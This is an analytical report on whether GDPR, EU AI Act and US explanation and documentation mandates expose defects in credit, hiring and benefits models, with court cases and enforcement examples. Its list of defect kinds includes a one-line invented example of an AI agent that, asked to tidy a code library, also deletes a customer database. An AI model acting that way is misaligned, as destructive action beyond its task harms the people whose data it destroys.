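# Do Legal Transparency and Explanation Mandates Find Defects in Deployed AI Models?

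## What the laws require and what counts as finding a defect

Transparency and explanation mandates are laws that make organisations disclose information about the computer models they use to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. A model is a program that turns data into a score, a prediction or a decision. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal or tell them how to obtain those reasons. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right to information about automated decisions since 2018. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a much larger set of duties.

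Finding faults is one of several things lawmakers want from these duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to judge whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. If that is right, disclosure should reveal hidden faults, but whether it does is an empirical question. A firm can send every required letter and complete every required file while its model keeps making the same mistake. A reporter can also find a mistake by analyzing data, even if it isn't in any file.

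An explanation mandate requires a firm to tell a person the reasons for an automated decision about them. A documentation mandate requires a firm to record how it built and tested a model and what the model's intended use is. Here, an artifact is any document that a mandate requires a firm to produce, such as a notice, an explanation, a technical file, a register entry, an audit summary or an incident report.

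### Six kinds of defect

A defect is a fault in a deployed model or its data that makes the model's outputs wrong, unlawfully unequal, unsafe or worse than claimed. There are six kinds, each with an invented example:

1. Wrong data about a person: a credit file contains an unpaid loan that belongs to someone else with the same name.
2. A coding error: a benefits program counts a one-off payment as monthly income.
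3. A badly chosen target: a hospital model predicts the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, so people who could never afford care look healthy.
4. Unequal results between groups: a hiring tool passes 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women.
5. Performance below what the seller claimed: a vendor advertises an alarm that catches eight infections in ten, and on the ward it catches four.
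6. Unsafe behaviour outside the assigned task: an AI agent with instructions to tidy a code library also deletes a customer database.

The standard measure of unequal results in US employment practice is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For women and the hiring tool above, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. An employer may still have a lawful reason for the gap, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that the tool is fair.

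Different people can notice different defects. An applicant whose refusal letter cites an unpaid loan she never had can see at once that the data are wrong, which a table of averages would not show. She cannot detect unequal results from her letter, because every reason in it may be true of her while the lender still refuses women more often than men. A badly chosen target is harder still to detect, because the data are right, the code runs as intended, and the model does well on tests that use the same target. To find it, someone has to ask what the target stands for. An artifact that helps find one kind of defect may therefore be useless for another, and a single verdict on "transparency" would obscure that difference.

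### Four questions for every case

Surfacing a defect means bringing it to the knowledge of someone who can act on it, such as the person affected, the firm's engineers, a supervisor or a judge. Four questions help to separate what the mandate contributed from what other things did:

1. Who found the defect?
2. From what material did they find it?
3. Did they need a mandated artifact to find it?
4. Did a correction follow?

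It is usually on record who found a defect and what material they used. Whether they needed a particular artifact is a counterfactual question that takes judgment. Suppose the applicant learns of the false loan from her refusal letter. She needed the letter, because without it she had no reason to check her file. Suppose instead that a reporter obtains ten thousand decisions through a court and finds a gap between neighbourhoods. If the firm had also published a statement on fairness, that statement contributed nothing to the finding. When an investigator learns from an artifact where to look but gets the proof elsewhere, it is fair to say that the artifact helped.

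A firm can correct a single decision by deleting the false loan, or correct the model by changing the rule that matched the wrong names. It can also withdraw the model, or pay a settlement without changing anything.

The public record is a skewed sample of how defects are found. Courts, reporters and regulators publish what they find, but engineers who discover a coding error while compiling a technical file can fix it without telling anyone outside their organization, so the public record doesn't show that the mandate helped. A short public list of defects found through artifacts is therefore weaker evidence against mandates than it looks, and the testimony of the people who write the files deserves more weight than its informality suggests.

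### Why a fine for a missing explanation is not a defect found

Regulators can fine a firm for failing to send a required explanation letter or for sending one that contains only boilerplate. Such a fine doesn't show that the model was defective, since it may have scored every applicant correctly. A lender can also send flawless letters about the outputs of a model with a badly chosen target.

The same separation appears in the AI Act's penalties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement arm for AI, can fine a company for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether or not the company's system has a defect.

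The fine still had a purpose, because people had a right to an explanation and did not get one. But if each breach of a mandate counted as a defect found, a mandate would appear to find defects whenever someone broke it.

Investigating a paperwork offence can still uncover a defect. An investigator who demands a missing explanation may receive the firm's records and see that the model used wrong data. The four questions then apply to that defect. A firm that cannot explain a decision may also have nobody on its staff who understands the model, which is a ground for suspicion but not proof of a defect. And a decision can break the law even when the output is right, for instance when a company leaves entirely to a computer a decision that the GDPR reserves for human judgment.

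### Who must write what, and for whom

The AI Act divides most of its duties between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The deployer uses it professionally. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the bank is the deployer and the seller is the provider. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act identifies these through Annex III, which lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and Annex I, which lists product laws, including those on medical devices. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots, have their own chapter.

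| Law | Artifact | Reader | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decisions, with meaningful information about the logic involved | People whose data the firm uses | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Reply to an access request: the person's data and the same information about the logic | The person who asks | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No paper of its own; limits on fully automated decisions and a right to contest them | The person affected | 25 May 2018 |
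| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical file | National authorities and outside assessment bodies | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use, with known limits and accuracy | Deployers | Same as Article 11 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer itself; results go to the national authority | 2 December 2027 |
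| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of a general-purpose model | AI Office on request; firms that build on the model | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident reports on high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026 on paper; no effect until the high-risk rules start |
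| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of an individual decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper; no effect before 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Adverse action notice, with the main reasons for a refusal or how to obtain them | The refused applicant | 1970s |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Summary of a yearly bias audit of a hiring tool; notice to candidates | The public; candidates | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
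| US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk | Model documentation and validation reports | Bank managers and examiners | First joint guidance 2011 |
| US medical device reporting rules | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | The Food and Drug Administration; the public, in edited form | 1984 |

Officials and business customers get the fullest documentation, while the person affected gets a letter. The technical file must contain the most detail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* lists its required contents, including the system's general logic, what its designers made it optimise for, the origin and cleaning of the training data, measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must also include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

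This list is well suited to finding three of the six kinds of defect, namely a badly chosen target, unequal results and performance below the claim. It is poorly suited to finding wrong data about a person, because the provider describes whole datasets rather than individual records. A coding error would show up only if it happened to affect the result of one of the tests, because Annex IV requires descriptions of the software but not the code itself. All the measurements come from the provider. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the outside assessment bodies must accept.

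The European Commission's *Recital 96* names public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and businesses such as banks and insurers as the deployers that should carry out the Article 27 impact assessment before they start using a system. Since the amendment, they may refer to or reuse parts of the impact assessment they already wrote under data protection law, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire template for the rest. This saves work but makes an assessor more likely to copy an old text instead of examining the system again.

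Incident reporting is the duty most directly tied to correcting defects. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, whereas sending a refusal letter creates no comparable duty to repair the model.

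### The AI Act timetable after the 2026 amendment

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were postponed. The European Parliament's *EP approves simplification measures and “nudifier” app ban* (2026) reports that members approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

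The amendment keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and most duties of their providers and deployers. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. European Union legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk duties excessive, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time.

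For systems already on the market, the change may be more than a delay. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that predates the new start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without a technical file as long as the design stays the same. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. So even in 2028, many of the private credit and hiring systems now in use may have no Article 11 file, and the first files will describe new or redesigned systems.

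General-purpose models follow a separate timetable. Their providers have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, but those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers must give one set of documents to the AI Office on request and another to companies that build the model into their own products. *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that Article 55 also requires incident reports for models with systemic risk, similar to the reports required by Article 73.

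For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets a 2025 start date for penalties with one exception, Article 101, the provision on fines. That article and the Commission's other supervisory powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under this part of the Act, a regulator can now demand a model's documentation and penalise a refusal. The documentation goes to the AI Office and to business customers, so outsiders will learn what it reveals only if one of those recipients publishes it.

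### Whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027

The AI Act's explanation mandate, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (critical infrastructure excepted) and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The GDPR's rules concern decisions without real human involvement, but Article 86 has no such limit, so it would also cover a decision that a loan officer signs after reading a score.

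The amendment did not change this article. The article is in Chapter IX, which has no special start date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), a guide for Austrian consumers from the country's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives the same date.

Nobody can yet use this right in practice. It applies to deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. While the amendment was still a proposal, the Commission explained to member states, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that duties such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect" because no entities are subject to them. The final law set different dates from the proposal but postponed the same three sections.

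Article 86 probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, even though it refers to Annex III by name and the annex is not postponed. Annex III only lists uses. Article 6 makes systems with those uses high-risk and exempts those that pose no significant risk. Article 111(2) leads to the same result, because any system in use today was on the market before December 2027, and the Act does not apply to the operators of such systems, including deployers, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, Article 111(2) would keep Article 86 ineffective after that date too for older private systems that nobody redesigns. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

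Applicants lose less from the postponement than it might seem. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does, especially since the Court of Justice interpreted it broadly in a 2025 credit-scoring judgment. Well before the postponement, a contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argued that Article 86 might have limited practical impact because of the existing GDPR right. The postponement most affects people whose cases were decided by a human who had a score to consult.

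### What can stand in for the missing evidence

No firm yet has to produce an Article 11 file, an Article 73 report or an Article 86 explanation, so evidence on what these documents reveal must come from older laws with similar requirements. For individual explanations, the closest equivalents are the US adverse action notice and the GDPR access request. New York City's published audits of hiring tools compare results across groups, but only by sex, race and ethnicity.

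Bank supervision is the closest match for the technical file, but the comparison makes the AI Act look stronger than it is. Besides writing documents, banks carry out model validation, in which people who did not build a model test it using its data, code and results, and examiners can question them about it. Under the AI Act, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently faces assessment by an outside body; providers of hiring or credit systems assess themselves. If bank examiners do find defects, it will matter a great deal whether they found them in the documents or in the tests.

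Medical device reports are the precedent for Article 73, and they will remain the main reporting channel for AI medical devices. Even after August 2028, Article 73 will require makers of these devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. If a diagnostic model misses a tumour, the report will still be made under the device rules.

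## Asking a firm to explain one decision

Under the GDPR, a person rejected by an automated system can write to the firm and ask why. This takes less money and expertise than any other way of looking for a defect, and she knows her own circumstances better than an auditor would. But it works only if the firm replies and addresses her particular case.

### Who may ask and what they can ask for

Anyone may ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but this right clearly covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can therefore send the data but decline to explain anything by saying that an employee made the final decision.

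Credit agencies also used to answer that they only calculate scores and the lender decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, the ruling means that producing a score can be an automated decision if the score determines whether the customer gets a contract. A refused customer may therefore be able to ask both the agency and the lender for an explanation.

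Getting an answer can take persistence. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes how researchers helped former content moderators use access requests to study their own jobs. Before writing to the employer, the workers looked up its privacy policy and data protection officer and listed the data they knew it had collected. They needed this list to notice what was missing from a reply. One web form sent its answers from a no-reply address, so nobody could object to an incomplete answer. When a company withheld data, the group sent up to three further requests.

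### What firms send back

The most careful test of the replies is in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited home insurance customers from 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer cited Article 15(1)(h) and asked their insurer how it had set their premium, inviting either a formula or a description. The researchers hid their involvement so that the insurers would treat the requests as ordinary.

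Two insurers did not reply, and three replied without naming any pricing factors. Another 17 named factors such as address, age or living area, and only four explained how any factor affected the price. One of the four, in Denmark, wrote that customers in neighbourhoods with few burglaries pay less. In a typical Swedish reply, the insurer listed the household's size, the customer's age and past claims, but refused to disclose the formula, saying it was critical to the business.

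Most of these replies would not help a customer catch an error. Someone who learns that her insurer considers living area still doesn't know whether it recorded 60 square metres or 160. Two Danish insurers did specify the personal data they had used. One listed the number of people in the household and the type of roof, which the customer could check.

Several insurers argued that there was nothing to explain. A Finnish company said that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another wrote that an employee had the final word. They may have been right in law, since a home insurance premium affects a person much less than a refused mortgage. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such studies, makes a similar caveat about the researchers' earlier Swedish work, in which three of seven insurers gave no information on the basic workings of the insurance.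 In another study in the review, 56% of cases needed a reminder before the company sent anything other than an automated answer, and 13% needed more than four.

Dexe and colleagues graded the replies but did not check the premiums, so nobody knows whether any of the 26 prices was wrong. Their results show that a customer with a wrong price would have had little information for finding the error.

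The pattern extended beyond insurance. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) reports a survey completed by data protection authorities in 21 of 30 European countries and interviews with experts from seven privacy organisations. Respondents thought firms should provide most of the listed kinds of information, but firms rarely or never did. Trade secrecy was a common reason for withholding it. Both studies predate the ruling that set the present standard, so firms' replies may have improved since.

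### A phone contract for ten euros a month

That ruling began with a customer in Austria, known in the court papers as CK. A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with her that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the logic of its assessment.

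The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, which was her score and that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). The decision became final, but the company sent nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused on the ground that the company had already done enough.

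CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient explanation would contain. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

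CK or someone helping her could have used these to recalculate the score. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify what it told her, a check close to a small audit.

The Vienna court had reason to want verification because the information the company had sent CK showed that she had very good credit standing, while the operator had refused her for lack of it. The company might have calculated two different scores or left out of her version something that the operator's contained, or someone might have made a mistake. The court referred the case to the CJEU, asking among other things whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the customer to check that it is true.

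The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complex the model is. A formula alone or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand either.

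The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An agency might write, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed explanations of this type in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss banking law centre, calls the approach a good one. Such an explanation would help a customer spot wrong data, since someone who has lived in the same flat for ten years would see the mistake immediately. If the agency gave women lower scores, however, the explanation would not reveal it. The customer also cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it describes the model accurately.

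On the contradiction in CK's own case, the CJEU said she was entitled to the profile the operator had relied on if the company had never sent it to her. If the two results really did differ, the company had to explain the difference.

The company's trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal. A firm that believes an explanation would expose one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (recent-ecl, 2025), a comment on a consumer law blog, points out that consumers still have no direct right to know how much weight an agency gives to each item. The authority or court may learn this and is better equipped to spot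 a fault, but its task under the ruling is to balance interests. The Vienna court had also asked whether it should check the accuracy of the information, and the CJEU's answer to that question covers only the balancing.

The case then went back to Vienna. After years of litigation, no court had established why the operator's information and CK's differed, so none had found a defect in the score. Her case still offers some support for explanation mandates, because she needed the company's reply to see the contradiction. Without the good score, she would have had only a refusal. The reply gave her a reason to suspect a defect, but the company then resisted the questions that would have settled whether there was one. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, asked whether the ruling truly adds transparency. It does for a customer who wants to know which of her data counted,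 but the expert's list would have been far more useful to one who suspects that the company's account is false.

### Two German fines for unexplained refusals

Two regulators in Germany have fined firms that would not explain why a computer had refused credit cards to apparently solvent customers. In the Berlin case, which concerned one applicant, the bank's online form asked about income, occupation and personal details, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP). The bank's algorithm then applied predefined rules to this information and to data from outside sources. The applicant had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he doubted the refusal and asked for the reasons, but the bank would not give him any he could understand.

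The Berlin authority fined the bank 300,000 euros in 2023 for this refusal to explain, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). The *Deutsche Kreditbank* entry in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, names the bank and lists three breaches, all concerning transparency or the applicant's ability to contest the decision.

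In Hamburg, a financial company refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The Hamburg authority fined it 492,000 euros, again for inadequate answers to requests for an explanation (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve how it handles such requests.

Neither authority's announcement gives a reason for the refusals. A good credit score does not show that a refusal was wrong, since a lender may have its own rules about existing debts, recent moves or signs of fraud. Enforcement Tracker's entry for Hamburg describes the applications as "incorrectly declined", but the authority's announcement contains no such finding. In both cities the customers suspected a mistake because they knew their own finances, but they had nothing that could confirm it. The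 correction reported in Hamburg was to the process for answering letters, so whatever made the computer refuse those customers may still be in use.

A regulator can go further by investigating. In September 2025 the Austrian authority decided a complaint about an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz-notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part and that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had been decisive. It learned this through its own investigation, since both companies had breached their duties to inform. The authority found that the decision was unlawfully automated and prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent. This finding did not address whether the score was accurate.

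### How US refusal notices lead to credit reports

American law gives people refused credit a more practical option. The lender must give the main reasons for the refusal and, if it relied on a credit report, name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any entry she thinks is wrong, which the agency must investigate. Even if the refusal letter is vague, the report lists accounts, dates and missed payments, the kind of detail that the insurers in Dexe's study mostly left out.

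Many credit reports contain errors. In the Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study, sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26% identified at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. The change altered a credit score for 13%, and for about 5% it improved the score enough that they might have paid less for a car loan. The study shows what a consumer can find once a notice has sent her to her report, at least when someone helps her read it. It does not measure how many errors the notices bring to light, because the participants were a sample of consumers rather than people whom a lender had just refused.

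German figures show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. SCHUFA told researchers that 31% of the individual queries it received in 2023 concerned negative entries, such as unpaid debts. idw, a German science news service, reports that 15% of those complaints were justified and that SCHUFA corrected the data.

The four questions have clear answers when the problem is wrong data about a person. The consumer finds the error in a credit report that she has a legal right to see, and the agency corrects it. In the United States, the refusal letter tells her which report to read.

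No comparable evidence shows that this route has found a faulty model, and the procedure makes such a discovery unlikely. A disputed entry goes back to the company that supplied it, which confirms or corrects it. If the entry is accurate but the scoring model treats it absurdly, for instance by counting a closed account as a new debt, the company confirms the entry and the dispute ends. The consumer never gets to question the calculation, and the agency's staff have no reason to look at it. Bank examiners are better placed to find such a fault because they can ask for the model itself.

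### Why separate readers miss a shared fault

A simple calculation shows why even honest and detailed explanations can fail to expose a coding error. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, and 3% of the refusals, or 300, happen because its program reads weekly wages as monthly ones. Someone who earns 700 euros a week appears to live on 700 a month. If 2% of all refused applicants ask for an explanation, and those with misread wages are no more likely to ask than the rest, the lender sends 200 explanations, of which about six contain the fault:

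10,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 6

The fault will almost certainly appear in at least one letter, since the chance that it affects none of the 200 applicants is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. But the six people who receive the affected letters do not know each other. If the letters give only low income as the reason, each person may believe it. If the letters include the income figure, some will notice the error and complain, and the lender will probably correct their wages one at a time as wrong data. The other 294 people will remain refused, and the program will keep making the same mistake. Anyone who compared the six letters would see within minutes that they all went to people with weekly pay.

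Ride-hailing drivers tried to do this in the Netherlands. Members of a British drivers' union made access requests to Uber and Ola with support from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit data trust, which gathers data from many people so that they can use it together. The drivers partly lost in the first court and appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases on 4 April 2023. In the first, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, Uber had deactivated the accounts of one group of drivers for alleged fraud without contacting them personally, and they lost much of their income. In the second, WageIndicator reports, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. In the third, also according to WageIndicator, drivers asked Ola about its "fraud probability score" and how it allocated rides.

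The drivers largely won their case against Uber at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the court treated several of Uber's processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay two dismissed drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of noncompliance.

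The courts decided what Uber and Ola owed the drivers, but not whether the fraud scores were right. A driver whom Uber wrongly accuses of fraud may be the victim of a defect, but he needs the reasons for the accusation to prove it, and the drivers in these cases spent years in court to win a right to those reasons. The three cases also involved only 13 drivers, too few to show much about how the systems performed on average.

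### What 2,440 requests revealed about a credit score

A much larger pool formed in Austria around the credit agency CRIF. Earlier, an electricity supplier had turned away a customer with a CRIF score of 446, although CRIF reportedly had no record of that person. noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, argued that a score without data behind it is inherently inaccurate. CRIF refused to explain the calculation. From this one case, the customer could not tell whether the nonsensical score was a one-off or how the system normally worked.

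noyb then coordinated access requests by 2,440 people. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports that the replies covered more than 40,000 queries by companies and 28,000 scores. CRIF scores run from 250 to 700. Women averaged 547 and men 522, while people in Vienna averaged 523 against 530 outside the largest cities. The average rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, so if the rise is steady, a 65-year-old scores some 104 points more than a 25-year-old. That is four times the gap between women and men.

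These averages alone do not prove a defect, because the participants were volunteers and older people or women may pay their bills more reliably. noyb also interpreted its own figures inconsistently, calling age the greatest influence but quoting its chair, Max Schrems, in the same announcement as saying that address mattered most.

The evidence about what goes into the score is stronger. CRIF had payment histories for only about a tenth of people in Austria, and according to noyb it confirmed that it has no information on income and assets. When noyb sued in June 2026, it argued that the score for the other 90% is based on address, age and gender and has little to do with their ability to pay. If so, CRIF's score measures creditworthiness less well than CRIF claims. CRIF told its business customers that neither the data protection authority nor the courts had ever objected to its scoring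 procedure, and defended its method as scientific. Settling the dispute requires comparing scores with what people paid. noyb announced such a comparison with a professor of financial mathematics in 2025, but its lawsuit still relied on the score's inputs and included no error rate.

CRIF's score is nevertheless the closest that GDPR requests have come to exposing a faulty model. An outside organisation found the pattern in replies that the law obliged CRIF to send, and could not have found it without them. So far, this has not led to a correction of the model. The Austrian Supreme Court did rule against CRIF in several cases that a lawyer had brought independently of noyb. According to noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026), the judges held that credit agencies may not take data from address publishers that collected it for marketing. This could remove much of the data behind the score, but the judges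 ruled on where the data came from, not on whether the score predicts anything.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) doubted it, because the binding articles guarantee only limited information and the phrase about an explanation of the decision appears in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell noted that firms might answer access requests with generic templates. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right was not "illusory", even though no single provision neatly set it out. They thought information was meaningful only if it enabled people to use their other rights. The CJEU reasoned much the same way in 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic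 AI* (2026) treats the question as settled.

Edwards and Veale raised a different objection, which the ruling does not resolve. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use individual rights, and that explaining one decision to one person is a poor remedy for harm to a group. They put more hope in duties that apply to a whole system, such as impact assessments and certification. Kaminski replied in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that the GDPR already combines individual rights with system-wide duties. Firms must also assess and audit their systems, and an individual's right to ask gives firms a reason to take those duties seriously.

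The evidence from single requests mostly favours Edwards and Veale. CK had a lawyer, a final judgment and a visible contradiction, and still did not learn what had happened to her score. The CRIF example complicates their case, because an organisation collected thousands of replies and so used an individual right to examine a whole system. Kaminski's point about incentives is harder to test, because a firm that repaired its model for fear of having to explain it would leave no public trace.

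In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that could weaken both Article 22 and access requests. Article 22 would be reworded so that a firm could rely on a contract to justify a fully automated decision even where a person could have made it. Firms could also refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company would have an obvious interest in alleging such abuse when a dismissed driver is preparing a lawsuit, or when it receives 2,440 coordinated letters. The proposal was separate from the AI Act amendment that became law in July 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, which suggests that the new wording had not taken effect by then.

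## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and sends her a letter listing the two factors that counted most against her. The letter can reveal a fault in the model only if two conditions hold. First, the listed factors must be the ones the model really used, a property researchers call faithfulness. Second, someone who reads the letter must be able to tell that the model should not have used them that way.

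### Points lost on a scorecard

Lenders have long used scorecards, tables that give an applicant points for each factor, which are added up into a score. To build one, a lender sorts past customers into bands, such as people who use less than 20% of their credit limit, and compares how common each band is among those who defaulted and those who repaid. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the lender turns this comparison into a value for the band and multiplies it by a weight from a regression. Because the score is a sum, anyone with the table can see where an applicant lost points once they have decided whom to compare her with.

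US law leaves that choice to the lender. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that requires adverse action notices, describes two acceptable methods. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

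An invented applicant shows how much depends on this choice:

| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 55 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 25 |
| Average of applicants near the pass mark | 30 | 40 |
| Shortfall against applicants near the pass mark | 20 | 10 |

Factor B is the main reason if the lender compares her with all applicants, and factor A is the main reason if it compares her with those who barely passed. Both answers are acceptable, but neither shows whether the model is sound, because both calculations use the assigned points without checking them. If a programmer had mistakenly reversed the points for factor A, the letter would still accurately list factor A as a reason.

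With only two factors, the lender could list both. Real models have many more, and according to the interpretation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The choice of comparison group can therefore determine whether a factor appears in the letter.

The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the interpretation allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads the shorter version cannot tell whether the model penalised her for moving recently or, because of a coding error, for staying too long. But the lender must give the true reason even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". Such an odd reason could make a reader suspect the model.

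Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* dates the two methods to 1982 and reports that the CFPB considered the accuracy of explanation methods for complex models an open question. In 2023 the CFPB asked for more detail. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a US legal blog, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

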